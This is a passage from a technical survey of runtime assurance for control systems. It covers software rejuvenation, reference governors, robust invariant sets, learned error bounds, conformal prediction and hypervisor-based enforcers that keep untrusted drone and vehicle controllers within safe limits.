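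A stable controller does not always meet this condition, because the actuators hold the last command during a reload. Suppose the corridor drone uses a faster law, u = −10(x − r), close to its set point. Its distance from the set point falls to 61 per cent of the starting value after 0.05 seconds of control. If the reload also takes 0.05 seconds, the distance falls further, to 30 per cent. But if the reload takes 0.3 seconds, the drone overshoots and ends up on the other side of the set point, at 1.2 times its starting distance.

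A persistent attacker can block progress by keeping the drone out of the switching ellipsoid whenever the drone is connected to the network. The backup controller could fly a stored route with the network off, but then nobody could redirect the drone. *Secure networked control via software rejuvenation* (2019) had already considered recoveries that need a connection.

The recovery mode from 2020 restores progress by connecting the drone too briefly for a new attack to take effect. Romagnoli and colleagues prove that it is safe and reaches every set point in a finite sequence under four conditions:

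1. Each set point has a recovery ellipsoid that the drone does not leave during a brief connection and the reload that follows.
2. The drone is in the first recovery ellipsoid when the mode starts.
3. Each switching ellipsoid lies inside the next recovery ellipsoid.
4. Every cycle brings the drone into a smaller ellipsoid around the current set point, until it reaches the switching one.

For linear plants, a single matrix inequality implies the first and fourth conditions. In the one-dimensional corridor calculation, this inequality requires the distance to shrink no matter when the reload ends. If the inequality fails, the designer can add a fixed period of backup control to each cycle.

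A recovery ellipsoid must also not extend below the ground. At level 0.01, the simulated drone's ellipsoid reaches at most 20 centimetres below the set point, and at level 0.001, at most about 6 centimetres. The drone therefore used smaller and smaller ellipsoids as it descended, at levels 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001. Smaller ellipsoids require shorter steps, so the descent took about half a minute.

### Joining many regions into one

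A chain of regions has an order, and the plant follows it. Thomas, He and Sentis (2018), in *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits*, instead let the untrusted controller move freely through the union of all the regions. They place a grid of equilibria across the state space and compute an ellipsoid Vₙ ≤ 1 and a backup law for each. The combined function is

V(x) = min over n of Vₙ(x),

and the backup controller applies the law that belongs to the smallest Vₙ. That law makes its own Vₙ fall. The minimum can never exceed Vₙ, so it falls too, and the plant stays in the union.

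In a long corridor, a union of small ellipses allows higher speeds near the walls than a single large ellipse. Suppose the vehicle can brake at 2 m/s² and drives between walls 100 metres apart, with a speed limit of 4 m/s. A single ellipse across the whole corridor allows only 1.6 m/s at 4 metres from a wall. A union of ellipses along the corridor, each reaching 8 metres to either side of its set point and up to 4 m/s, allows 3.5 m/s there, close to the true limit of 4 m/s. If e is the distance past the set point, the law u = −e/4 keeps the vehicle in its ellipse without exceeding the brakes' limit. This law only keeps V constant. Adding a little damping would make V fall, but would require slightly smaller ellipses.

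Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose motor could hold it still up to 1 radian from upright. They combined 50 ellipsoids, each allowing for the linearisation error near its equilibrium. A tracking controller then tried to follow targets that broke the angle limit, broke the speed limit, or would have carried the pendulum just past the point where the motor could still bring it back. The pendulum stayed within its limits each time. In the last test, the motor braked at full torque early enough to stop the pendulum inside the safe region.

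The command switched rapidly at the edge because the enforcer took over and handed back control at almost the same value of V. Choosing the grid is also difficult. Thomas and colleagues set its density by trial and error, since the computation needed to check how well the ellipsoids cover the space grows quickly with the number of variables. A gap in the grid reduces the usable space, but the proof still holds because each ellipsoid is safe on its own.

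### Reference governors

A reference governor gives the untrusted component less authority. That component may request a set point r, but a trusted controller operates the actuators. The governor sits between them and applies a set point v that may lag behind the request. *CPU- and GPU-Based Parallelization of the Robust Reference Governor* (2025) gives the standard update:

v_new = v_old + κ(r − v_old),  0 ≤ κ ≤ 1.

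The governor applies the requested set point when κ = 1 and keeps the old one when κ = 0. *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) describes a governor that chooses the largest κ for which the predicted motion stays within every limit.

A Lyapunov function can replace the prediction. In the pendulum's units, the motor can hold a lean of v radians with a constant torque of −sin v. Recentring the pendulum's function gives

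V(x, v) = (θ − v)² + ½(θ − v + ω)².

The angle limit of 0.5 and the torque limit of 1 then allow a region up to the level

Γ(v) = min{(0.5 − |v|)², (1 − sin |v|)²/8}.

The governor accepts v if V(x, v) ≤ Γ(v). From rest at upright, the furthest set point it accepts is about 0.224 radians, so if the request is 0.4, κ is 0.56. The governor can move the set point again as the pendulum leans towards it. But the region shrinks near the angle limit, where each step from rest covers at most 45 per cent of the remaining distance.

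An explicit reference governor moves the set point continuously. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (2014) turns the limits on the state into a limit, Γ(v), on the Lyapunov function V(x, v), and slows the set point so that V stays within it. The governor does no optimisation while the machine runs. In the usual form, the set point's velocity is the product of a direction and a safety margin, such as Γ(v) − V(x, v). *Spacecraft Attitude Control with Nonconvex Constraints* (2019) interprets the margin as the distance to a violation if the set point stayed fixed at its current value. When the margin reaches zero, the set point stops, V falls and the margin grows again. According to *Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (2026), the limits therefore hold for any requested set point.

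This method requires a suitable V for every constant set point, a condition that *Optimization-Free Constrained Control with Guaranteed Recursive Feasibility* (2026) states formally. Standard governors also usually assume a convex allowed set, which excludes a room with a pillar in it. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) extends them to a connected collection of convex pieces. If the machine updates its model as it runs, the only safe set points under the new model may lie off the line between the old set point and the request, where the standard governor cannot find them.

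A governor suits a neural network that plans routes, because the network never sends a motor command and the designer needs no escape time. The governor does not protect against an attacker who alters the trusted controller, so software rejuvenation adds the reload and the timer for that case.

### Motions without a resting point

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so it has no ordinary equilibrium in flight. Steady level flight becomes an equilibrium if the designer leaves horizontal position out of the state. The remaining variables (airspeed, altitude, attitude and rotation rates) are constant under a constant input, and a Lyapunov function can define a region around those constant values. Keeping the state inside this region can prevent a stall, but it can't prevent the aircraft from hitting a mountain because the state doesn't include horizontal position.

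In still air, an aircraft that circles at constant speed keeps a constant distance from the circle's centre and a constant heading relative to the circle, so the circle is an equilibrium in these coordinates. A mission can then move from one circle to the next. However, the circles take up a lot of room. At 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the radius is about 71 metres, so the circle doesn't fit in a valley less than 140 metres wide. In wind, a constant bank no longer produces a circle over the ground, so the distance and relative heading don't stay constant.

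Manoeuvres such as a landing flare are not steady in these coordinates either. For these, a designer can surround the planned trajectory with a funnel, a moving sublevel set Vₜ ≤ 1 centred on where the plant should be at time t. Thomas and colleagues prove that the union of these sets is safe if the tracking law decreases Vₜ and every set satisfies the limits on state and input. The individual sets are not invariant, because the plant moves from each into the next. The trajectory must also cover all future time, so it has to end in something the plant can keep doing, such as resting or circling.

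Their enforcer applies the control law for whichever point of the trajectory has the smallest Vₜ, regardless of the planned timing. Where the trajectory nearly crosses itself, the plant may jump to a different part of it. Their simulations used only regions around equilibria, so they did not test the result for funnels.

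## What must be known about the plant

Every guarantee so far concerns a set of equations. It carries over to a real machine only if five assumptions hold:

1. The equations of motion are correct up to an error of known size.
2. The actuators can deliver the forces that the proof relies on.
3. Commands take effect within a known time.
4. The enforcer knows the state, or knows how wrong its estimate can be.
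5. The plant does not change during operation without the enforcer noticing.

If an assumption about the plant is false, the plant can leave the safe region even if the proof is correct. The usual remedy is to assume a bound on the model's error instead of exact knowledge, which generally makes the safe region smaller.

### Robust invariance

A set S is robustly invariant under a control law k if no permitted disturbance w can drive the plant out of it:

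x(0) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 and every signal w with |w(t)| ≤ w̄.

*Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (Pordal, Sharifi and BaniAsad, 2026) uses this definition with a version of Nagumo's condition that must hold for every permitted disturbance. The disturbance w may vary in any way within its bound, so it can represent a gust, friction or a wrong coefficient in the model.

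For the balanced pendulum, let w be an unmodelled torque in the same units as the motor's torque, so that ω' = sin θ + u + w. This adds (θ + ω)w to V', which is at most w̄√(2V). Without the disturbance, V falls at a rate of at least γV, with γ ≈ 0.586. Together,

V' ≤ −γV + w̄√(2V).

On the boundary V = c, the right side is zero or negative if

w̄ ≤ γ√(c/2).

For c = 0.125, the limit on the torque is about 0.146. For a one-metre pendulum with a one-kilogram weight at the end, this corresponds to a sideways push of about 1.4 newtons on the weight. The limit is lower than necessary because it combines the slowest decrease of V with the strongest effect of the torque, which occur in different states. Checking each boundary point separately gives about 0.2. With a stronger torque, some states on the boundary move outwards and the proof fails.

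The tolerable torque shrinks with the region:

| Region | Tolerable torque |
|---|---|
| V ≤ 0.125 | 0.146 |
| V ≤ 0.0125 | 0.046 |
| V ≤ 0.00125 | 0.015 |

A smaller set is not always safer. The backup law pushes back in proportion to the deviation, so its response is weak near the equilibrium, while the disturbance is equally strong everywhere. If the torque can reach 0.1, the level c must be between about 0.058 and 0.125. Below that range the disturbance can push the pendulum out of the set, and above it the linear law requires more torque than the motor can supply.

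*Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a spacecraft example with the same property. The control law makes each of two deviations from a natural orbit obey x' = −x + w. A box of deviations is robustly invariant exactly when it contains the whole range of the disturbance w.

Disturbances can also delay or prevent the return of control to the untrusted controller. A constant torque of 0.1 brings the pendulum to rest at a lean of 0.1 radians, where V is about 0.015. If the inner neighbourhood is V ≤ 0.0125, the pendulum never reaches it, and an enforcer that waits for it to do so never returns control. If the torque is at most 0.03, return is still guaranteed, but the bound on the return time rises from 3.9 to 6.7 time units (2.1 seconds for a one-metre pendulum).

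The largest control-invariant set shrinks as well. A disturbance of up to 0.146 can leave the motor only 0.854 units of torque to stop an outward swing. The highest speed at which the pendulum can safely pass through upright falls from 0.87 to 0.78 radians per time unit.

### Robust ellipsoids

The semidefinite program for ellipsoids needs one more term to account for disturbances. For a linear plant x' = Ax + Bu + Ew with |w| ≤ 1, the condition that Pordal and colleagues use is equivalent to

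AQ + QAᵀ + BM + MᵀBᵀ + λQ + (1/λ)EEᵀ ≤ 0,

where λ is a positive number. As before, the ellipsoid is xᵀQ⁻¹x ≤ 1 and the backup law is u = MQ⁻¹x. The last term accounts for the most that the disturbance can add. For a fixed λ the problem is convex, so one program finds the largest ellipsoid together with its backup law, and the designer repeats it for several values of λ.

In one dimension, the condition is easy to solve by hand. For x' = −kx + ew, the best choice of λ gives √Q ≥ e/k, so the safe interval must extend at least e/k to either side of the equilibrium.

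The ellipse found earlier for the pendulum, θ² + (θ + ω)² ≤ 0.25, has a decay rate of 1 instead of 0.586. The same calculation shows that it tolerates a torque of 0.25. It is larger and more robust than V ≤ 0.125, although the program that produced it did not include disturbances.

How the designer describes the error matters as much as its size. Suppose the pendulum's weight is 20 per cent heavier than the model assumes. The motor then accelerates it by a sixth less than expected, a torque error of up to 0.167. That exceeds the limit of 0.146, so a designer who treats the error as an arbitrary disturbance can't prove that V ≤ 0.125 is safe. But the error is proportional to the motor's torque, so it shrinks to zero as the pendulum approaches equilibrium. A designer who writes it as (θ + ω)/3 can show that V still falls everywhere in the region.

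Pordal and colleagues measured the benefit of this kind of description for a drone's orientation. Their equations use quaternions, which represent an orientation by four numbers and avoid the singularities of roll, pitch and yaw angles. They proved that the nonlinear part of these equations is at most a fixed multiple (about 0.26 for tilts up to 60 degrees) of the rotation rate. They compared this proportional bound with a constant worst-case bound across 120 combinations of limits on angle and rotation rate. The proportional bound gave a safe ellipsoid for all 120 combinations, while the constant bound gave one for only 35. Where both worked, the proportional bound's ellipsoid had a median volume 1.49 times as large.

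They also simulated a 28-gram drone whose position controller commanded extreme tilts to reach a target 29 metres away. The drone flipped over without the filter. The filter blends in the backup law as the state nears the ellipsoid's edge, and it kept the drone's rotation from level below about 45 degrees, against a limit of 60. On a fast circular path, the largest rotation was about 48 degrees. A disturbance torque equal to a tenth of the motors' limit on each axis acted throughout. Its size always equalled the assumed bound, so the simulation doesn't show what happens when a disturbance exceeds that bound. Its direction followed a fixed schedule and wasn't chosen to be the worst for the current state.

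The proof that commands respect the motors' torque limits also has a gap, because it leaves out the torque the drone adds to the command to cancel a gyroscopic effect. With the drone's stated inertia and the maximum permitted rotation rate, this torque alone could reach 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ N·m, above the limit of 10⁻⁴ N·m on each axis.

### Interval bounds on reachable states

Interval methods enclose the state in a box and calculate how the box's lower and upper limits move. Abate and colleagues use a property called mixed monotonicity. They separate the influences that raise each rate of change from those that lower it, so they can bound the rate from the corners of the box. This turns a plant with n state variables and a disturbance into a system with no disturbance and 2n variables, which are the limits of the box. One simulation of this system gives a box that contains every reachable state.

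When the vehicle coasts on a slope, the lower limit on its distance from the wall falls at a rate equal to the upper limit on its speed. This gives the worst case for the enforcer's prediction, which is 3.98 metres from the wall at 4.1 m/s.

The same limits can prove invariance without a simulation. If every lower limit would stay or rise and every upper limit would stay or fall, the plant can't leave the box. No box in angle and speed has this property for the pendulum, because at its largest angle such a box contains states that are still moving outwards. Abate and colleagues allow for this by applying the test in transformed coordinates, where the box is a tilted one. With s = θ + ω, the pendulum under its backup law obeys

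θ' = s − θ,  s' = −s − (θ − sin θ) + w.

In the region where |θ| ≤ 0.5 and |s| ≤ 0.5, θ' is never positive at θ = 0.5, and s' is at most −0.479 + w̄ at s = 0.5. The same holds on the opposite sides with the signs reversed. The state therefore stays in the region for any torque up to 0.479, more than three times the limit for V ≤ 0.125. The region covers about 60 per cent of the largest control-invariant set, compared with 33 per cent for V ≤ 0.125. Both regions use the same backup law, so the improvement comes entirely from the shape.

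### Actuator limits and delays

The vehicle's condition d ≥ v²/4 assumes that the brakes deliver 2 m/s², and even slightly weaker brakes lead to a collision. The designer should therefore base the condition on the weakest braking that the vehicle is certain to have, whatever its load, temperature or battery charge.

An enforcer can't correct a wrong assumption about actuator strength by relaxing its constraint during operation. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized Control Invariance Conditions for Uncertain Input-Constrained Nonlinear Control Systems*, simulated a pendulum using a barrier function that is valid only if the motor is unlimited. The filter adjusted the constraint online so that some permitted command always satisfied it, but the pendulum still left the safe set. A smaller set that they had checked against the motor's limit in advance remained invariant.

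According to *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned controllers in radio networks, runtime assurance research also tends to confuse safe states with recoverable ones. The paper requires the fallback to have stronger actuation than the learned controller it replaces, but not every plant needs this. For example, the vehicle's brakes are only as strong as its motor, and they suffice if the enforcer acts early enough.

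A delay gives the previous command more time to do harm. If braking starts τ seconds after the enforcer decides on it, and the vehicle may accelerate fully until then, the condition is

d ≥ vτ + τ² + (v + 2τ)²/4.

At 4 m/s, a delay of 0.1 seconds raises the required distance from 4 to 4.82 metres. If the delay has no upper limit, no distance is enough.

A long delay makes the pendulum's backup law harmful, because the torque arrives so late that it reinforces the swing. In the linear model, the law u = −2θ − 2ω stops balancing the pendulum when the delay reaches π/(3√3) ≈ 0.60 time units, or 0.19 seconds for a one-metre pendulum. The region V ≤ 0.125 stops being invariant at a shorter delay. An enforcer can compensate for a known delay by using the commands already on their way to predict the pendulum's state when its own command takes effect. Only the uncertain part of the delay then needs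 an extra margin.

### Estimated states

Sensors rarely measure the whole state exactly, and an enforcer that treats an estimate as exact can accept a state that is already lost.

Let x̂ be the estimate and e the error. For a quadratic V centred on zero, √V behaves like a distance, so

√V(x) ≤ √V(x̂) + √V(e).

Suppose the pendulum's angle is uncertain by 0.03 radians and its speed by 0.04 radians per time unit. Then √V(e) is at most about 0.058. To be sure that V(x) ≤ 0.125, the enforcer must require V(x̂) ≤ 0.087, which removes about 30 per cent of the region's area.

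The backup law also uses the estimate, so the error can throw off its value of θ + ω by up to 0.07 and its torque by up to 0.14. The torque error acts like a disturbance and uses up nearly all of the tolerance of 0.146, so a margin on the set isn't enough on its own.

The error bound can change as the machine runs. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, update it at every step with a rule of the form

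new bound = ρ × old bound + effect of the disturbance,  0 < ρ < 1.

Old estimation errors shrink over time, while new disturbances add to them. In the example, a simulated mass on a spring with a damper, ρ is 0.67 and the error bound settles at about 6.8 times the disturbance bound, measured by the estimator's Lyapunov function. The filter plans 40 steps ahead and tightens the limits at each step by the error predicted for that step. It kept the mass within its limits for 60 steps, although the unfiltered commands broke them immediately. The test was favourable because the estimator was given the exact starting state and the disturbances were small.

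Abate and colleagues represent an uncertain state as a box and look for a command that is safe for every state in the box that also lies in the safe set. The enforcer can ignore the rest of the box because the proof guarantees that the true state is in the safe set. In a simulation with two state variables, the true state stayed safe even though the box repeatedly extended beyond the safe set, and each command took about 3 milliseconds to compute. The box's bounds account for ordinary sensor errors but not for readings that an attacker has falsified.

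### Physical faults

Damage can make a correct model wrong in the middle of a mission. The original Simplex architecture has no answer to this, because its safe region and backup controller both depend on the undamaged plant. RSimplex adds a monitor for such changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, write the plant as

x' = Ax + Bu + f(x, t),

where f is small when the plant is healthy and grows after a fault. In their example, damaged wheels increase the friction on a cart that balances a pendulum.

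The monitor calculates a smoothed version of f from the measured state and the command the actuators received. Because this calculation includes the command, a bad command from the untrusted controller does not look like a physical fault. If the result exceeds the largest value possible for a healthy plant, the enforcer switches to the backup controller. As in ordinary Simplex, it also switches if the state is about to leave the safe region.

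The backup controller adds a correction that cancels most of the measured f. Wang and colleagues prove that the damaged plant then stays within a distance ε of an ideal, fault-free model. They define an outer ellipsoid that is invariant for the ideal model, and a smaller one whose boundary is at least ε inside it. If the switch happens in the smaller ellipsoid, the ideal model stays in that ellipsoid and the damaged plant stays in the outer one.

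Researchers tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft's pitching motion and varied the model error. In 5,000 runs with different starting states and fault times, a fault tripled the size of the error and changed its frequency. The monitor detected the fault within 0.2 seconds in 99.9 per cent of the runs. It missed a similar fault that oscillated 150 times per second, because the monitor's smoothing removed most of the signal. The check on the region's boundary would still catch such a fault, but later.

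Another simulation combined a software fault with two physical ones. The untrusted controller began sending random commands at 0.25 seconds, and the enforcer switched at 0.56 seconds, when the state reached the edge of the smaller ellipsoid. The aircraft then returned to equilibrium despite both physical faults. The second physical fault made the error ten times as large as in the healthy aircraft. The state briefly left the smaller ellipsoid but remained in the outer one, as the theory predicts.

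The proof requires the designer to state in advance a bound on f for every fault that may occur. It also assumes that faults are separated by a minimum time and that sensors and actuators keep working. The guarantee therefore does not cover actuator faults such as the loss of a propeller.

### Models learned from data

Where physics gives no useful bound on the model error, engineers can estimate one from data. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting unknown functions, gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each state x. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger elsewhere. The designer picks a number s and assumes that the true value lies within sσ(x) of the prediction. The usual proofs of such bounds assume a limit on how sharply the unknown function can vary. The data alone can't confirm that limit, because the function may spike between two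 measurements.

The 2023 paper by Brunke and colleagues uses the same idea with five neural networks in place of a Gaussian process, and the disagreement among the networks serves as σ. The networks learn the error in h', the rate of change of the barrier function. With μ and σ now describing h' itself, the enforcer requires

μ(x, u) − sσ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

so it needs more margin where the networks disagree.

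A test of this method used a real Crazyflie, a drone that weighs about 30 grams. It moved only vertically, and the filter could change its thrust by at most 8.6 per cent of the hovering value. The drone was hovering at about 1.4 metres when the untrusted controller reduced the thrust to 3 per cent below the hovering value. Without a filter, the drone sank to the floor. A filter based on the simple physical model alone failed to keep it in the safe set, but a filter with the learned correction and s = 3 succeeded. This difference is direct evidence that a small model error can make an enforcer fail on a real machine, although the flights cover only a simple motion.

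The formal guarantee is much weaker than these flights suggest. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most one ninth of any distribution lies more than three standard deviations from its mean, so the bound holds with a probability of at least 8/9 at any one instant. If that probability were exactly 8/9 and errors at different instants were independent, the bound would hold at 100 successive instants in only about one run in 130,000. If the independent errors were also normally distributed, it would do so in 87 per cent of runs. The drone can stay in the safe set even if the bound fails briefly, but the theorem gives no probability for a whole flight.

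#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a bound without assuming how the errors are distributed. An engineer measures the error of the model in n calibration trials, sorts the results, and takes the value at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The next error is no larger than this value with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 99 trials and α = 0.1, the bound is the ninetieth smallest error.

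The measured quantity can be something other than model error, such as recovery time. If an engineer times 99 recoveries of a real pendulum from randomly chosen states, the next recovery has at least a 90 per cent chance of taking no longer than the ninetieth shortest of those times. An enforcer could use that time instead of the cautious formula ln(1/ε)/γ if a one-in-ten chance of a longer recovery were acceptable.

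The theorem assumes exchangeability, meaning the new trial could have appeared anywhere among the old ones without changing the probabilities. A hostile controller breaks this assumption by choosing the states from which recovery takes longest. Even without an attacker, successive errors in one flight depend on each other. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for the time series it studies.

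The bound also has to hold at every step of a flight. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) adds up the failure probabilities of the steps and derives a bound on the Lyapunov function that holds with high probability over the whole run. This is simple but needs a lot of data. If the total failure probability over 100 steps is to stay within 5 per cent, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.05 per cent, which takes at least 1,999 calibration trials. A ten-minute flight at 100 steps per second would need about 1.2 million trials. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) instead combines the errors along a trajectory into a single score, which gives tighter bounds.

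The enforcer can make old data unrepresentative, because a new control law takes the plant to different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) adds a margin M to the conformal bound, where M limits how much the new law can increase the error. The guarantee then depends on M being large enough, so someone has to justify M too. The paper also raises the bound to allow for an unlucky calibration set. With 1,000 trials, α = 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of an unlucky set, the bound moves from the 901st smallest error to the 948th.

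*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) describes adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the error bound during operation. The method widens the bound after an error exceeds it and gradually narrows it otherwise. This controls the long-run average share of errors that exceed the bound, but several could still occur in a row, which may be enough to cause a crash. The online controller in *Neural Barriers* also starts with a wide interval, while its model is still poor, and narrows it as data arrive, so it intervenes more than necessary at first and less later.

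### Choosing and testing the error bound

The designer chooses the bound on the disturbance, and the proof assumes it is correct. If the bound is too small, the machine may meet disturbances that the proof doesn't cover. A bound that is too large can leave no safe set at all. For example, no control law can keep the pendulum upright if the disturbance can exceed the motor's torque. Designers also have a reason to underestimate the bound, since a smaller one usually gives the untrusted controller more freedom. It is therefore better if someone other than the designer tests the bound.

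The basic test is to run the machine and compare its motion with the model. For the pendulum, the unexplained torque at each moment is

w = ω' − sin θ − u.

An engineer can record this value over many runs and check that it stays within w̄. The runs should include the conditions hardest on the model, such as a full load, a low battery or strong wind. They should also include disturbances that push in the worst direction, which for the pendulum is the direction of θ + ω. Brunke and colleagues similarly calculated, after each flight, the percentage of errors that fell within three standard deviations.

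Tests can refute a bound but can't prove it. If 300 independent flights show no violation, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such flights would violate the bound. That falls far short of aviation's standard, so the rest of the case for the bound has to come from physical limits, such as the maximum wind allowed for flight.

The comparison can continue during operation, as in RSimplex. If the unexplained torque approaches w̄, the enforcer can switch to the backup controller while the state is still well inside the region. This gives early warning of gradual changes such as wear, but a sudden change may exceed the bound before the monitor reacts. The backup controller then has to recover a plant for which the proof no longer holds.

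## Protecting the enforcer and its timing

Every proof so far assumes that the enforcer's program runs exactly as written and finishes on time. But the enforcer usually shares a computer with the untrusted controller. A faulty or hostile controller might overwrite the enforcer's memory, use up the processor time the enforcer needs, or send commands directly to the actuators. The guarantee would then fail even though the proof is correct.

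### Temporal enforcers

A control computer runs several tasks, such as reading sensors and steering, and a scheduler in the operating system decides which task uses the processor. Each task runs once per period and must finish by a deadline, often the end of the period. A task that runs too long can miss its own deadline and make other tasks miss theirs.

The scheduler gives each task a budget, a fixed amount of processor time per period, and pauses any task that uses it up, which protects the other tasks. But a paused task still hasn't produced its command, so De Niz and colleagues add a temporal enforcer, a short verified routine that runs just before the deadline if no command has arrived. It sends a simple command chosen in advance, such as hover. It works alongside the logical enforcer, which checks the commands.

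The researchers tested both enforcers on a Parrot minidrone flying indoors behind a virtual fence. The logical enforcer's SMT solver, Z3, had no guaranteed limit on its running time, even after they sped it up with caching. When a check took too long, the temporal enforcer made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. Late checks became less frequent as the caching improved. The researchers don't report how many flights they made, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not measure its reliability. The fallback would be needed even after a long series of flights without a late check, because the next check could still take too long.

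In this version, the temporal enforcer depended on the operating system to call it, so an operating system crash could have disabled both enforcers at once.

### Mixed-trust computing

An operating system such as Linux is too large to verify in practice. A hypervisor is a much smaller program that sits underneath the operating system, runs it in a virtual machine, and controls which memory and devices it can use. Earlier designs used verified hypervisors to keep trusted and untrusted programs completely apart, so a safety-critical function could not use any untrusted software. *Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (de Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) instead splits each critical task into an untrusted part, which runs in the virtual machine, and a trusted part, which runs in a hypervisor called uberXMHF.

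Each period proceeds as follows:

1. The untrusted task starts, and so does a timer in the hypervisor.
2. The untrusted controller reads the sensors and computes a command.
3. The logical enforcer checks the command and replaces it if necessary. It runs in the virtual machine, but the hypervisor prevents other software from changing its memory.
4. If a checked command is ready before the timer expires, it goes to the actuators and the trusted task does not run.
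5. Otherwise, the timer interrupts the virtual machine, and the trusted task sends a safe command before the deadline.
6. If the untrusted task produces a command after that, the system discards it, because it may rely on old sensor readings.

The controller can delay the logical enforcer, which has to wait for a command to check, but not the trusted task, which needs nothing from the virtual machine. The hypervisor uses a separate hardware timer and blocks the virtual machine's access to it. The hypervisor also takes control first when the computer is switched on, so the trusted tasks run even if the operating system never starts.

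#### A worked timeline

The timer should expire as late as possible, to give the untrusted task the most time. If D is the deadline and R is the longest time the trusted task can take to finish once the timer has expired, the timer expires at

E = D − R.

Suppose the period and the deadline are both 100 milliseconds, and the trusted task runs for at most 10. If it is the only trusted task, R is 10 and E is 90. But trusted tasks don't interrupt one another, which makes them easier to verify. With a second 10-millisecond trusted task on the same processor, the first may have to wait for the second to finish. R is then 20 and E is 80. In the worst case, a period without a command looks like this:

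| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The untrusted task starts |
| 80 ms | The timer expires, but the other trusted task has just started |
| 90 ms | The other trusted task finishes, and this one starts |
| 100 ms | The trusted task has sent its safe command, exactly at the deadline |

If the timer expired at 90 milliseconds, the command could arrive 10 milliseconds late.

Reserving this time makes the tasks harder to schedule, because a working untrusted task must now always be able to finish within 80 milliseconds. De Niz and colleagues checked this condition for randomly generated sets of tasks. In sets of ten tasks, the share that passed began to fall once the tasks needed more than about 20 per cent of the processor's time. Tasks with short periods cause much of the difficulty, since all the trusted tasks can delay them at once. For example, five trusted tasks of 10 milliseconds each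 can fill an entire 50-millisecond period.

#### Choosing the safe command

The trusted task does not read the plant's state, so its command must be safe in every enforceable state. For the vehicle approaching the wall, a constant acceleration of −2 m/s² meets this requirement because it stops the vehicle and then backs it away.

No constant torque can keep the pendulum in the region V ≤ 0.125. If it passes through upright at 0.5 radians per time unit, it needs a torque of −0.5 or lower to stay in the region. At the same speed in the other direction, it needs at least +0.5. A trusted task would therefore have to read the sensors and compute the backup law, which takes more time and means more code has to be verified. A hover command works for a drone only because a flight controller keeps the drone balanced, so that controller has to be trustworthy too.

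### Tests with failed software

De Niz and colleagues ran the system on a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap computer, using one processor core. In one test, two tasks with periods of 100 and 170 milliseconds tried to exceed their budgets. Their trusted counterparts started about 80 and 150 milliseconds into their periods and ran for about 8 milliseconds each. Both start times match the formula with R = 20.

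In another test, the tasks had periods of one and two seconds, and each trusted task was designed to run for 10 milliseconds. After about 4.08 seconds, the researchers triggered a kernel panic, which permanently stops the operating system. No untrusted task ran again, but both trusted tasks kept running once per period.

The log also shows a timing problem that a safety proof has to allow for. The untrusted task last finished at 3.32 seconds, and the trusted task first ran at 5.15 seconds. Every one-second period had an output, but these two outputs were 1.83 seconds apart. De Niz and colleagues expected this, because a working controller may finish early in its period, while the trusted task runs at the end of the next one.

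For the vehicle, such a gap could cause a collision. With a control period of half a second, the enforcer lets the vehicle coast at 4 m/s when it is 6 metres from the wall, which is safe only if it starts braking within half a second. If the next command takes almost a full second to arrive, the vehicle is only about 2 metres from the wall and needs 4 to stop. To allow for the longest gap, the enforcer should permit coasting only from 8 metres or more. Alternatively, the system can release every command at the end of its period, which makes the gaps equal but adds a delay that the enforcer has to include in its prediction.

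The researchers also built a drone application in which a mission controller sent a velocity command every 50 milliseconds to a flight controller running the PX4 autopilot. They ran it on the real computers with a simulated drone, and caused temporary and permanent failures. After a permanent failure of the mission software, the trusted task kept sending the hover command and the simulated drone kept hovering. These tests covered crashes and delays. The argument that the system can stop an attacker from breaking out of the virtual machine relies on the proof of the hypervisor's memory protection.

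### Blocking other routes to the actuators

An enforcer must also be the only route by which untrusted commands can reach the actuators. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) use seL4, a formally verified microkernel (a minimal operating-system core), to enforce this on a drone. They run the network software in one isolated compartment, and the flight controller and a command monitor in another. The network software can only place messages in shared memory, and the monitor checks them before the flight controller acts on them.

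The drone needs both isolation and the monitor. Isolation alone would let through a correctly formed command that is dangerous in the drone's current state. Without isolation, compromised network software could bypass the monitor. The design works with existing autopilots, but Amorim and colleagues assume that the flight controller itself has not been compromised.

### What "verified" covers

In *Verifying Drones with Enforcers*, de Niz (2019) presents separate evidence for the enforcer's logic, its timing, its protection and the physics of the drone. A complete case also needs evidence about the compiler, which translates the enforcer's source code into machine code.

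| Layer | What a proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe region | The backup law keeps the plant in the region | The plant's equations and error bounds |
| Source code | The program applies the intended rule | The rule is the right one |
| Compiler | The machine code behaves like the source code | The processor works correctly |
| Schedule | Trusted tasks meet their deadlines | No task exceeds its stated running time |
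| Hypervisor | Untrusted software cannot change protected memory | The memory-protection hardware works |

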